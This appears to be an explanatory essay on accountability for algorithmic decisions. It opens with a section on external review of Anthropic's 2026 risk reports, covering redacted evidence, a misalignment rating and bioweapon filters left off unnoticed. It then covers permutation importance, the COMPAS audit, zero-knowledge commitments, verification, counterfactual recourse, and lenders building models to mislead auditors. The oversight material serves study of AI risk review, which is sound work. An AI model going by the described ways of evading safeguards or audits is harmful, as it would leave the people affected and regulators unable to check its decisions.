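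Anthropic's August report runs to 186 pages and covers February to July 2026, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary by a security blogger. Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low". It also revised an earlier verdict on chemical and biological weapons after discovering a gap in its own safeguards. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, filters against bioweapon requests had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months. Anthropic had not noticed, so even a fully candid February report could not have told readers about the gap. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, found the August document moderately reassuring, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it".

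An outside reviewer can test part of that presumption. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, read a private version of the August report and other internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

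*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's report. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was consistent with the private estimate, but only readers of the private version could tell how close that estimate was to two.

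METR published its own measurement on the same day, and Anthropic's control over the evidence affected it more. Most of the METR team judged that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, and it printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know where evidence is missing but have to trust METR about what it showed.

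Missing evidence can change a conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the scores of released models alone can be read as showing one sudden jump in an otherwise unchanged pace. That reading no longer fits when the unreleased models are added. METR was allowed to publish this evidence, but outsiders can't tell whether the redacted evidence is stronger or weaker.

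Reviewers can also catch mistakes in what a company does disclose. METR (2026) examined the automated-research section of the February report and found that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey counted a missing answer as a "no". The reviewers considered the evidence inadequate but accepted the conclusion because later evidence, including METR's own tests, supported it.

The terms of such reviews vary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) draws only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. For the system card of Claude Mythos 5.1, a September 2026 model, METR (2026) drafted a summary, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the result. Anthropic also supplied much of the evidence (scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and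 an interview), and METR added a few tests of its own. Because "externally reviewed" covers both arrangements, it helps to find out who chose the evidence and who could change the text.

### Permutation importance

Importance scores are the part of a model-centric explanation that comes closest to the model's logic. A common one is permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced for random forests in 2001. The analyst takes a table of cases, shuffles one column so that each person receives somebody else's value, runs the model again and measures how much worse it does:

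PI(j) = error with column j shuffled − error on the original table

A column that the model does not use scores zero. The method needs only a way to query the model and a table of cases with known outcomes, so it works on any model.

The loan example has no repayment records, so it is simpler to count how many decisions change. Shuffling t can affect only the 200 applicants whose i − 2d is at least 20 and below 30. Of these, 180 have lived at their address for two years or more. Each has a 10% chance of drawing a value below two, so on average 18 approvals become refusals. The other 20 are recent movers. Each has a 90% chance of drawing a value of at least two, so on average 18 refusals become approvals. In total, an average of 36 decisions out of 1,000 change, or 3.6%.

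That looks like a minor input. Yet of the 100 applicants who moved recently, the lender refuses 20 solely because they moved. The address rule decides 20% of the outcomes in the group it was aimed at, and the importance score comes out at less than a fifth of that because the group is small. When the share of people in the sensitive range is the same among movers and non-movers, as it is here, the score is

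2 × b × q × (1 − q)

where b is the share of applicants in the sensitive range (0.2) and q is the share of recent movers (0.1). If half the applicants had moved recently, the same model with the same rule would score 10%. An importance score thus describes a model together with a population. A regulator who compared the scores of two lenders could mistake a difference between their customers for a difference between their rules.

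The usual version, which counts errors instead of changed decisions, can give an even lower score. Suppose 20 of the 36 changed decisions were right before the shuffle and wrong after it, and the other 16 were the reverse. The error rate then rises by 4 in 1,000, a score of 0.4 percentage points. A score this low means that the address rule barely helps the lender predict repayment, which is a good argument for dropping the rule. An outsider could easily read the same score as evidence that the rule barely affects anyone.

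The score has two other weaknesses, neither related to small groups. It has no sign, so Ben cannot tell from 3.6% whether a recent move counts for or against him. Readers of the importance scores that Durham Police published for its reoffending model face the same difficulty. Shuffling also breaks the links between columns. If people with high incomes usually carry high debts, shuffling debt will produce applicants the lender never sees, such as one with an income of 15 and a debt of 60, and the score will partly reflect how the model treats them.

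### Audits of outcomes

An auditor looks for patterns in the model's decisions without examining its logic, for example by submitting pairs of applications that differ in a single respect. The technique is older than machine learning, and Deeks mentions its use to detect discrimination when people bargain over cars. If an auditor submitted each of the lender's 1,000 applicants twice, once with one year at the address and once with five, the two decisions would differ for 200 of them. This 20% figure measures the rule itself, regardless of how many applicants have moved.

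Paired applications require the lender's cooperation, or at least a way to submit invented applications. Otherwise the auditor has to compare real decisions. In the example, recent movers need an i − 2d of 30 and everyone else needs 20. If the two groups have equal finances, their approval rates differ by 20 percentage points, the same as before. If recent movers are also poorer, the gap is wider, and the auditor cannot tell from approval rates alone how much of the gap comes from the rule.

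The best-known audit of this second kind concerns COMPAS, the risk score that US courts use. For *Machine Bias* (2016), Angwin, Larson and colleagues at ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was charged with a new crime within two years. They treated a medium or high score as a prediction of re-arrest. Their data give these rates:

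| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Re-arrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Medium or high score, among people not re-arrested | 45% | 23% |
| Low score, among people re-arrested | 28% | 48% |
| Re-arrested, among people with a medium or high score | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica stressed the second and third rows. Among people who were not re-arrested, Black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to have received a medium or high score. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, answered with figures like those in the last row. A score is calibrated if people with the same score are later re-arrested at the same rate whatever their race, and COMPAS scores nearly met that standard for the two groups.

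Both sides had their numbers right, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why the numbers conflict. Let p be a group's re-arrest rate, PPV the share of people with a medium or high score who are re-arrested, FNR the share of re-arrested people who had a low score, and FPR the share of the others who had a medium or high score. In a group of N people, the correct warnings number N × p × (1 − FNR). Each correct warning comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones. Dividing the false warnings by the N × (1 − p) people who were not re-arrested gives

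FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If COMPAS were redesigned so that PPV was 61% and FNR was 38% for both Black and white defendants, their re-arrest rates of 51% and 39% would still produce FPRs of about 41% and 25%. No score can equalise PPV, FNR and FPR across groups unless the groups have the same re-arrest rate or the predictions are perfect.

This result means that an audit can't show that a developer did something wrong just by finding a difference in false alarms, since a carefully calibrated score will produce one. The difference may still be unacceptable. A defendant who would not have been arrested again has reason to care about false alarms, while a judge needs the score to mean the same for everyone. Choosing between these concerns is a question of justice that more data will not answer. The data are also limited, because arrests depend on where police patrol as well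 as on who commits crimes.

An audit of outcomes cannot identify the mechanism that produced them, which is why Rudin objected to ProPublica's further inference that the score itself depended on race.

### Proving that everyone faced the same model

Documents, scores and audits can explain decisions only if the model they describe is the one that made them. A dishonest lender could publish a card for one model and run another, or let an employee choose whom to refuse and blame the software. Edwards and Veale mention cryptographic assurances as a defence against secretly switching systems. They class these assurances under model-centric explanation because they concern procedural regularity, meaning that the same procedure applies to everybody.

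Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) worked out such a scheme for lawyers in *Accountable Algorithms*. It has three steps when applied to the loan model M.

1. Before it accepts applications, the lender combines M with a secret random number r to compute a short string, c = Com(M, r), and publishes c. This is a commitment. Nobody can work out M from c, and the lender cannot feasibly find a different model that yields the same c.
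2. For an applicant with record x, the lender issues its decision y and a proof of this statement: "I know an M and an r such that Com(M, r) = c and M(x) = y."
3. The applicant, or a regulator, runs a public checking program on c, x, y and the proof. If the statement is false, the program will almost certainly reject it.

The proof is zero-knowledge, so it reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement. Ben could confirm that the lender's committed model refuses someone with an income of 50, a debt of 12 and one year at the address, and Ana could confirm that the same model refused her, but neither would learn anything else about the formula. Ben would also see his record as the lender entered it, so he would notice if a clerk had typed his debt as 21 instead of 12.

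Everyone must be able to see that there is only one commitment c, because if the lender gave Ana one commitment and Ben another, both proofs would pass. The scheme also guarantees only consistency, so a lender can commit to an unfair model and validly prove that it applied that model to everyone. Kroll and colleagues therefore want developers to prove further properties of the committed model, for example that it does not use a particular field on the form.

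In 2017, using cryptography to verify machine-learning systems was largely a proposal, and Edwards and Veale could cite only limited work on it. The obstacle was the amount of computation, since the prover must turn every arithmetic step of the model into part of a proof. In *zkLLM*, Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) produced a proof for a complete run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes, and the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. This is far too slow for a chatbot that answers millions of people, but it would be tolerable for a disputed decision that took a bank a week to make, and a credit model is much smaller.

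### Proving that the model has a property

Formal verification treats the model as a mathematical object and proves a statement about it for every possible input, whereas testing covers only the cases somebody tried. The usual procedure is to express the model and the opposite of the desired property as logical constraints, then give them to a solver, a program that either finds values that satisfy all the constraints or proves that there are none.

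For the loan model, a regulator might want to know that extra income never turns an approval into a refusal. The solver searches for two applicants with the same debt and the same time at their address, where the one with the higher income is refused and the other is approved. No such pair exists, because the margin rises with i, and the solver's proof covers every possible applicant. The regulator might also ask whether time at an address can ever change a decision by itself. It can, and the solver might return an applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 12, whom the model refuses after one year at the address and approves after two. This is Ben's case, found without looking at any real applications, but the search doesn't show how many people are in his position, which the audit measured.

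Checking a model's properties is much harder for neural networks. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved that checking even simple properties of a common kind of network is NP-complete, so the time required can increase very rapidly as networks grow. They still verified several properties of networks with 300 units each, designed for an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Commercial language models are many orders of magnitude larger. Ensembles of decision trees, which lenders use, are often easier to check because they consist of comparisons with fixed thresholds.

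Morales, Gisolfi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Robust Model-Centric Explanations for Critical Decision-Making*, applied a solver to a random forest of ten trees that classifies breast masses from 30 measurements. They started from one patient's record and checked whether any record within a small distance would receive the other label. If the solver proved that none would, they enlarged the distance by 1% and checked again, until the solver found such a record. Each proof guarantees that every possible record within the distance checked gets the same label, including records unlike any in the data.

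Morales and colleagues use "model-centric" differently from Edwards and Veale. They mean that the method reasons from the trained model rather than from a sample of data, as they say LIME and SHAP do. Each result still starts from one record, so Edwards and Veale would call it subject-centric. Pooling the results makes the information model-centric in Edwards and Veale's sense. The forest had misclassified 17 test cases, and the pooled results suggested that correcting them would take an increase of 5 to 10% in one measurement, the worst concavity of the mass. Two other measurements, which LIME and SHAP both ranked as highly important, often needed only a tiny change to overturn a correct diagnosis. A hospital could respond by measuring those two more precisely. However, the pooled pattern is a statistic about the test patients and lacks the certainty of the individual proofs.

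A proof also covers only the property that someone chose to state. A lender could prove that a higher income never hurts an applicant, advertise that result, and not mention that it never used the solver to check the effect of addresses.

### What a refused applicant can work out

Suppose the lender honestly provided a full model card, importance scores, a paired audit, and a proof with every decision. Ben would know what the model is for and which loans it learned from. He would also know that it counts recent moves against applicants, that 20% of recent movers lose a loan because of this rule, and that the same model assessed him and Ana. A regulator could use this information to start an investigation, and might well want the lender to justify or remove the address rule.

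Ben would still not know why the lender refused him. Suppose 40 of the 100 recent movers have an i − 2d of 30 or more and get their loans. The lender refuses the other 60, 20 of them because of the address rule. From everything published, Ben can work out only that there is a one in three chance that he was refused because he moved. He could find out for certain from his own figures, since 50 − 2 × 12 is 26, but only if he had the formula or somebody ran the model again on his record.

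## Explaining one case by contrast: what would have changed the decision

Ben would have a counterfactual explanation if someone reran the lender's model on his record and told him that it would have approved him with one more year at his address.

### Why this rather than that

Explanations of this kind rest on the idea that people who ask why something happened want to know why it happened rather than something else. In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Peter Lipton notes that a cause can explain an event to one person but not to another. A farmer may explain a famine in India by the drought, while an official of the World Health Organization explains it by the government's failure to stock enough food. Lipton thinks they are answering different questions. The drought explains why India had a famine this year rather than in other years, and the missing reserves explain why the famine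 happened in India rather than in some other country. *Explainable AI* (2017) calls the event in such a question the fact and the alternative the foil. It reports that most philosophers and psychologists who study explanation think every why-question has a foil, even if the speaker leaves it out.

Philosophers disagree about what a good answer must contain. David Lewis proposed that it should cite a cause of the fact that would not have caused the foil, had the foil occurred. Lipton objects with the case of Smith, who developed paresis, a late complication of syphilis, while Jones did not. If both men had syphilis, Smith's infection does not explain why he rather than Jones developed paresis. Yet it passes Lewis's test, because Smith's infection could never have caused paresis in Jones. Lipton therefore requires an actual difference between the cases, meaning a cause in Smith's history that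 has no counterpart in Jones's. He concedes that this account is too simple as it stands, for instance when the cases differ in several causes at once.

Ben's refusal has more than one true explanation, depending on whom he compares himself with. If he asks why the lender refused him but approved a neighbour with the same income and debt who has lived next door for five years, the answer is the address rule. If he asks why it approved a colleague who also moved last year and owes the same but earns 60, the answer is income.

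Lipton adds that people often compare Smith with another person because they can't make the comparison they would prefer, with Smith himself in a world where he stayed healthy. Nobody can observe that world. This obstacle disappears with a trained model, because anyone who can query it can submit Ben's own record with one entry changed.

Tim Miller's review of the social science, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), gives a practical reason to answer this way. People ask only for contrastive explanations because a full list of causes is too much to take in, and whoever answers needs to know only what differs between the two cases. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben, who thinks traditional theories of explanation can handle contrast without a separate theory. Ben can use a contrastive answer even if Ruben is right.

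Contrastive and counterfactual explanations also differ slightly. According to *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), contrastive explanations clarify the difference between two outcomes, such as two treatments, while counterfactual explanations look for small changes to the input that lead to a different outcome. The distinction is less clear when there are only two outcomes, as with a loan.

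### Searching for the nearest approval

The lender's model would approve infinitely many altered versions of Ben's record, so a method has to pick one. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, pick the nearest. They look for the altered record x′ that solves

arg min (over x′) max (over λ) of λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

x is the person's actual record, x′ is the altered one, f(x′) is the model's output for x′, and y′ is the output the person wanted. The squared term penalises an altered record whose output differs from y′, and d measures how far that record is from the real one. λ sets the weight of the squared term relative to the distance. In practice, the search raises λ until the output is close enough to y′.

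This search holds the model's weights fixed and adjusts one row of data, the reverse of training. Like training, it can stop at a local minimum, a point that is better than those nearby but not the best overall. Wachter and colleagues therefore start the search from several random points and keep the best result.

The distance they recommend is

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where the sum runs over the features k, and MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k. To compute it, one takes the feature's median in the data, measures how far each person is from that median, and takes the median of those gaps. Dividing by it makes a change count as small if people in the data commonly differ by that much. The formula adds up absolute differences because this tends to put the whole change into a few features and leave the rest alone, which makes the result easier to communicate.

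Wachter and colleagues tested the effect of the distance on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade average and their entrance exam. They asked what would have given each of five students an average predicted score. For a white student with a weak exam result, the three distances they tried gave these answers:

| Distance | Grade average (actually 2.7) | Entrance exam (actually 18.3) |
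|---|---|---|
| Squared differences, unscaled | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared differences, scaled by spread | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Absolute differences, scaled by MAD | 2.7 | 34.9 |

The unscaled distance treated one point of grade average as equal to one point on the exam, so the search produced a grade average that no student could have. It also assigned values such as −1.0 to race, a field that can only be 0 or 1. To prevent this, Wachter and colleagues ran the search once with race set to 0 and once with it set to 1, then kept the result closer to the original case.

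For the two Black students, the nearest counterfactual changed their race as well as their exam score. One of them would have needed to score 33.5 on the exam instead of 28.0 and to be white. This is evidence that the network's scores depend on race. The counterfactuals for the three white students did not change race, although they came from the same network. Wachter and colleagues conclude that a counterfactual that omits a protected characteristic cannot show that the characteristic was irrelevant.

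Wachter and colleagues' other example is a network that scores diabetes risk among women of Pima heritage from eight variables. They asked what would bring a woman's risk score to 0.5. One woman would have had that score if her two-hour insulin level had been 154.3, and another if both her glucose and insulin had been at specific levels. Wachter and colleagues compare these explanations to the thresholds doctors already quote to patients. The explanations are short and precise, but a patient cannot simply set her insulin to a given level.

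### Ben's three routes

Any one of three changes would have got Ben his loan. Suppose the median absolute deviations among the lender's past applicants are 10 for income, 8 for debt and 2 for years at the address.

| Change | Size | MAD | Scaled distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income from 50 to 54 | 4 | 10 | 0.40 |
| Debt from 12 to 10 | 2 | 8 | 0.25 |
| Years at address from 1 to 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |

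If distance is measured in raw units, the nearest change that would have reversed the decision is one more year at his address, so that is what Ben's letter says. If the units are scaled, the letter says instead that owing 2,000 less would have been enough. Both letters are true, but the second does not reveal that the address rule exists. Squaring the scaled differences before adding them would give a third answer, that he needed to earn about 1,100 more and owe about 1,400 less.

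The applicant pool also matters. A lender with the same formula but customers whose time at an address varies more might have a deviation of 5 for that feature. One more year would then count as a change of 0.20, and the lender's letter to Ben would mention the address. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes two such lenders. A year in a job is equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in the other's. The paper calls this kind of scaling somewhat arbitrary from the applicant's side. Ben cares about the money, time and effort each change would take, and the spread of other people's records is a poor guide to that.

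The lender chooses the distance measure, usually without telling anyone. If it doesn't want to discuss its address rule, it can choose a measure that keeps the rule out of most letters without writing anything false. Wachter and colleagues leave the measure open to refinement for each task and suggest giving people several counterfactuals instead of only the nearest one.

### Several answers at once

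The best-known method for producing such a set is DiCE, from *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2019). *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) writes its objective as

min Σ [L(x′ₖ) + λ₁ d(x, x′ₖ)] − λ₂ det(K)

The sum runs over the suggestions x′ₖ. L is a penalty for failing to change the decision, and d is again a distance scaled by median absolute deviations. The new part is the determinant of K, a table of how similar the suggestions are to each other. If each entry is 1/(1 + distance), the determinant for two suggestions a distance D apart is 1 − 1/(1 + D)². This is zero if they are identical and approaches one as they move apart, so the search favors suggestions that are far apart. Three well-spread suggestions could show Ben all three of his routes, including the address.

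DiCE does not always find changes that work. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) reports that all of DiCE's suggestions on two credit datasets changed the model's decision, but on hospital triage data the share ranged from 68% to 99%. A longer list of suggested changes makes the model easier to copy.

### Changes a person can make

A diverse list may still contain changes that nobody could carry out. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering inputs that are within their control. Their method searches only a set A(x) of feasible actions for a person with record x:

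min cost(a; x) such that f(x + a) = approve and a is in A(x)

Some features, such as age in a model that favours the young, are excluded from the set of permitted actions. Others can change in only one direction; for example, people can gain a doctorate but not lose one. For models that add up weighted features, an integer-programming solver either finds the easiest action on a grid of permitted values or proves that none exists. The method of Wachter and colleagues cannot prove this, because its search can miss an action that exists. Running the solver repeatedly produces a "flipset", a list of the easiest actions for different combinations of features.

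Ustun and colleagues measure the difficulty of recourse as the largest percentile shift that any one feature needs. At a difficulty of 0.20, a person has to move past a fifth of the population on at least one feature. They audited credit models and found that routine development choices affect recourse. On records of 30,000 card holders, they strengthened a standard penalty that makes a model use fewer features. The error rate barely changed, but the median difficulty nearly doubled from 0.20 to 0.39, and some people lost recourse. They lost it because of a field recording whether they had ever defaulted, which they could not undo. Replacing that field with one for recent defaults would restore recourse for them.

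They also trained a model on data that excluded everyone under 35, to imitate the shortage of young people in real credit records. Under this model, the median cost of recourse for young adults was 0.66, compared with 0.14 under a model trained on all ages. Both models approved the same share of applicants, so the difference came from the missing training data.

Restricting the search to feasible actions also has a drawback. In the law-school example, a recourse method would never produce the explanation that a student would have scored better if she were white, because she can't act on it. Yet that explanation exposed the network's dependence on race. Barocas and colleagues warn that explanations that focus on the easiest changes may hide the role of fixed characteristics and lead people to believe they controlled the outcome. An auditor looking for discrimination should therefore search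 without the restriction, even if letters to applicants should include only feasible changes.

### Changes that bring other changes

Recourse methods output new values for the fields on a form, and people have to work out how to reach those values. One item in a flipset from Ustun and colleagues, for a man in German credit data, consists of halving the loan, repaying it four months sooner, building up his current account, dropping his co-applicant, finding a guarantor and no longer being unemployed. Barocas and colleagues object that such advice assumes that each field corresponds to an action and that nothing else changes while the person acts.

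Ana's case shows what can go wrong. She has an income of 40 and a debt of 15, and the lender might truthfully tell her that it would have approved her with an income of 50. She finds a job in another town that pays 50, moves, and applies again. Her years at the address are now zero, which raises her threshold from 20 to 30, and her new i − 2d is only 20. The lender refuses her again because of her years at the address, which it left out of its letter.

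When features are connected, an applicant may also need to change less than the counterfactual suggests. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, imagine a bank that approves anyone whose salary plus five times their savings reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 is $25,000 short. A method that treats salary and savings as independent recommends either $5,000 more in savings or a $25,000 raise. But if people save 30% of their salary, a $10,000 raise also adds $3,000 to savings, which is enough for approval.

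They therefore search over actions and use a causal model to work out the effects of each one. For 50 rejected people in German credit data, recommendations that ignored causal links required on average 39% more effort than theirs under a logistic regression and 65% more under a decision tree. The researchers calculated these differences from causal equations they had fitted themselves, and nobody carried out the advice.

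Fitting the equations is the weak point. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020) proves that two causal models can agree with every observation and every experiment, yet disagree about what would have happened to one particular person. If an action affects other features, no amount of data can in general guarantee that it will work. In a simulated loan market where the researchers knew the true equations, advice from a wrongly assumed linear causal model succeeded for only 19% of people when the lender used a logistic regression, and for 80% and 94% with two other kinds of lending model. A method that averaged over many possible equations succeeded for everyone in all three settings, though it recommended somewhat larger changes and still required knowing which features affect which.

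Wachter and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They deliberately leave out causal models because such models are hard to build and harder to explain to lay people. They also point out that counterfactuals can help people find mistakes in their records. If a clerk had entered Ben's debt as 12 when it was really 10, Ben could find the error from the letter about debt, without a causal model. This defends using counterfactuals to check records, but it does not help Ana, who took the letter as advice.

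Barocas and colleagues list further assumptions that can fail:

- Advice may conflict with the rest of a person's life, for example if it favours staying in a job that someone wants to leave for better health insurance.
- More of a good thing may stop helping. A model could favour people with two to four years in their job over those with five.
- A lender also sets an interest rate. It could describe the route to an expensive loan and leave the applicant unaware that a cheaper one was possible.

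They doubt that lenders can fix these problems by learning more about each applicant, since this would mean collecting details of health, family and plans that a lender should not have.

### Advice that expires

A lender may retrain its model before an applicant has had time to follow even good advice. Counterfactuals that require the smallest changes are the most likely to be invalidated, because they stop right at the decision boundary. If Ben cuts his debt to 10, his margin is exactly zero, and the slightest rise in the threshold would get him refused again. *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (2020) proved a trade-off between keeping the required change small and reducing the risk that a model update invalidates the advice. It also found that updates reflecting new time periods, new places and corrected data invalidated some advice.

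Barocas and colleagues describe a legal reply from Wachter and colleagues, who want the law to treat a counterfactual as a promise. The lender would have to approve anyone who makes the recommended changes, even if its model has since changed. This would move the risk to the lender, which controls the model, but it would also give lenders a reason to offer only cautious advice.

*Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) introduced ROAR, which builds in this caution by considering a range of possible future models and looking for a change that would still work under the least favourable one. If Ben's lender might raise both thresholds by up to 3, he would need to cut his debt by 3,500 instead of 2,000, a scaled distance of 0.44. If it might raise them by 5, the distance for cutting debt rises to 0.56. Another year at the address has a distance of 0.50 and leaves him a margin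 of 6, so it becomes the nearest safe change. Requiring robustness can therefore affect which feature Ben is told to change, as well as by how much.

ROAR's recommendations can be overly cautious. *Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* (2024), which proposes a rival method, found that ROAR changed at least half of the features and recommended changes up to 30 times larger than the rival method did. With neural networks, the average recommended change could exceed the distance between the two most different people in the data. *RecourseBench* (2026), a project that reruns published methods, reproduced only 36 of 72 ROAR figures to within 15%. The validity figures mostly matched, but the cost figures often did not.

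Later methods try to provide the same safety while requiring less change from the user. *Optimal Robust Recourse with L^p-Bounded Model Change* (2025) keeps ROAR's framework but looks for the optimal change when the model can shift only by a limited amount. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) trains a set of plausible models and gives the user one setting, the minimum average probability of approval that the advice must reach across those models. One approach surveyed in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) returns a region of acceptable records, so that a person who slightly misses a target still succeeds.

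Until recently, nobody could say which of these works best because researchers chose their own model changes to test each method. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, compared six robust methods and two ordinary ones on four datasets. They generated the counterfactuals once, then altered each neural network in eight ways, including retraining it from a different random start, on resampled data and with a different architecture. Their robustness score is the share of altered models that still give the desired output.

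The scores depended heavily on the kind of change. One method, which carries a probabilistic guarantee against small random changes to a network's weights, scored 94% against such changes on a breast cancer dataset but 11% against networks retrained from a new random start. The guarantee doesn't cover retraining, so both results are compatible with it. But small weight changes are the mildest kind of update. They altered fewer than 1% of the networks' predictions, while retraining on resampled data altered about 5%. The original method of Wachter and colleagues scored between 50% and 96% on the same dataset.

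RobX moves each suggestion towards a stable region where the model approves similar records. Its robustness score never fell below 99.4%, but its suggestions required larger changes. On a home-loan dataset, its stricter setting required changes about 40% larger than its balanced setting and was no more robust. Kostrzewa and Zięba also show that a robustness score can make a method look better than it is. ROAR scored 93% on a wine dataset, but the score left out more than a quarter of its suggestions because they had failed on the original model.

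For a lender that retrains every few months on similar customers, these results are encouraging. But all the retrained networks learned from much the same data, so the benchmark does not show what would happen to the advice in a recession.

Applicants can also cause the change themselves. Suppose lenders advise people to close unused credit cards, and thousands do so without becoming any better at repaying. The number of cards then predicts repayment less well, and closing them may no longer help applicants under the next model. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) proves that, without further assumptions, neither ordinary counterfactuals nor causal recourse is guaranteed to stay valid under this feedback. Of the kinds of recourse it compares, only advice aimed at improving the real outcome, here the chance of repaying the loan, has that guarantee.

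### Models built to mislead the search

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) showed in *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* how a dishonest lender could mislead an auditor who checks whether two groups need equally large changes to be approved. Many methods, including DiCE and that of Wachter and colleagues, start at a person's record and change it step by step to improve the value of their formula, so where they stop depends on where they start. Slack and colleagues trained models in which searches from the real records of both groups found approvals at similar distances, but a small, hidden adjustment to the favoured group's records led the search to much nearer ones.

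They tried this on data about crime in US communities, where the desired prediction was low risk. The average cost of recourse was 35.7 for mostly Black communities and 35.3 for the others, so the model would have passed the audit. After the hidden adjustment, the cost for the others fell to 1.8, about a twentieth. The model was almost as accurate as an ordinary one. With three other search methods, the cost fell by a smaller factor, between 2.3 and 4.5.

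Slack and colleagues also tested defences. Starting the search from a randomly disturbed copy of the record nearly removed the advantage, and the manipulated model also lost accuracy. Using smaller models or searching over fewer features helped too. The attack assumes that the model's owner knows which method the auditor will use, although published audit standards might reveal this. If a solver is guaranteed to find the nearest record that would be approved, like the one Ustun and colleagues use for simpler models, its result does not depend on where the search starts.

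### Who hears about the address rule

An honest lender with an exact search can still send letters that mislead as a group. Suppose every refusal letter contains the nearest counterfactual, measured with the scaled distance. Anyone with query access could check each counterfactual by submitting the altered record, and the lender could attach a proof that its committed model approves that record. Suppose also that the 60 recent movers it refuses have each spent one year at their address and have enough debt to pay some off.

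A second year at the address lowers an applicant's threshold by 10 and counts as a distance of 0.50. Gaining the same 10 by paying off debt counts as 0.625. For the 40 applicants whose i − 2d is below 20, the nearest approval therefore combines a second year with a lower debt, and their letters mention the address, even though the lender would have refused them however long they had stayed. The other 20 were refused only because they had moved. For those with an i − 2d above 22, such as Ben, at 26, the nearest approval requires only a lower debt, so their letters don't mention the address. If the 20 are spread evenly over the range, this applies to about 16 of them.

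*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes sufficient from necessary reasons and finds that nearly all existing counterfactual methods supply a single type of sufficient reason. Paying off 2,000 is sufficient for Ben's approval but not necessary, because he could instead earn more or wait. The letter does not mention these alternatives.

Ben can act on his letter and will probably get his loan next time, but the letter gives him no grounds to contest the address rule. A regulator that collected all 60 letters would find the rule in about 44 of them. It would also misjudge whom the rule had harmed, unless it reran the model with only the address changed.

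## Explaining one case by weights, similar cases and confidence

Ben could have learned about the address rule from a letter listing how much each entry on his form counted for or against him. Such a list is called a feature attribution. LIME and SHAP are the best-known methods for producing one, and both can work on any model that accepts queries. Other subject-centric explanations show a person similar past cases, a profile of people who got the same decision, or an estimate of how reliable the decision is.

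### LIME: a linear model around one case

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). A model that is too complicated to summarise as a whole may still be nearly linear around a single record. LIME fits a linear model around that record in four steps.

1. Make many altered copies of the record. For a text, this means deleting words; for a form, it can mean adding random noise to the numbers.
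2. Submit each copy z to the model and note the output f(z).
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original record x: π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²). The width σ sets the size of the neighbourhood.
4. Fit a linear model g with few features, choosing its coefficients to minimise Σ π(z)(f(z) − g(z))².

The coefficients of g are the explanation. Suppose an expert applies this to Ben's margin and, for simplicity, weights all copies equally. Income gets a coefficient of 1 and debt gets −2, as in the lender's formula. The coefficient for time at the address depends on the neighbourhood. If the copies' values range from 0.5 to 1.5 years, none crosses the two-year mark and the coefficient is zero. If the values are spread evenly from 0 to 4 years, it is 3.75 points a year, and if they are spread evenly from 0 to 10 years, it is about 0.96. None of these figures describes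 the actual rule, which adds ten points at the two-year mark and none at any other time.

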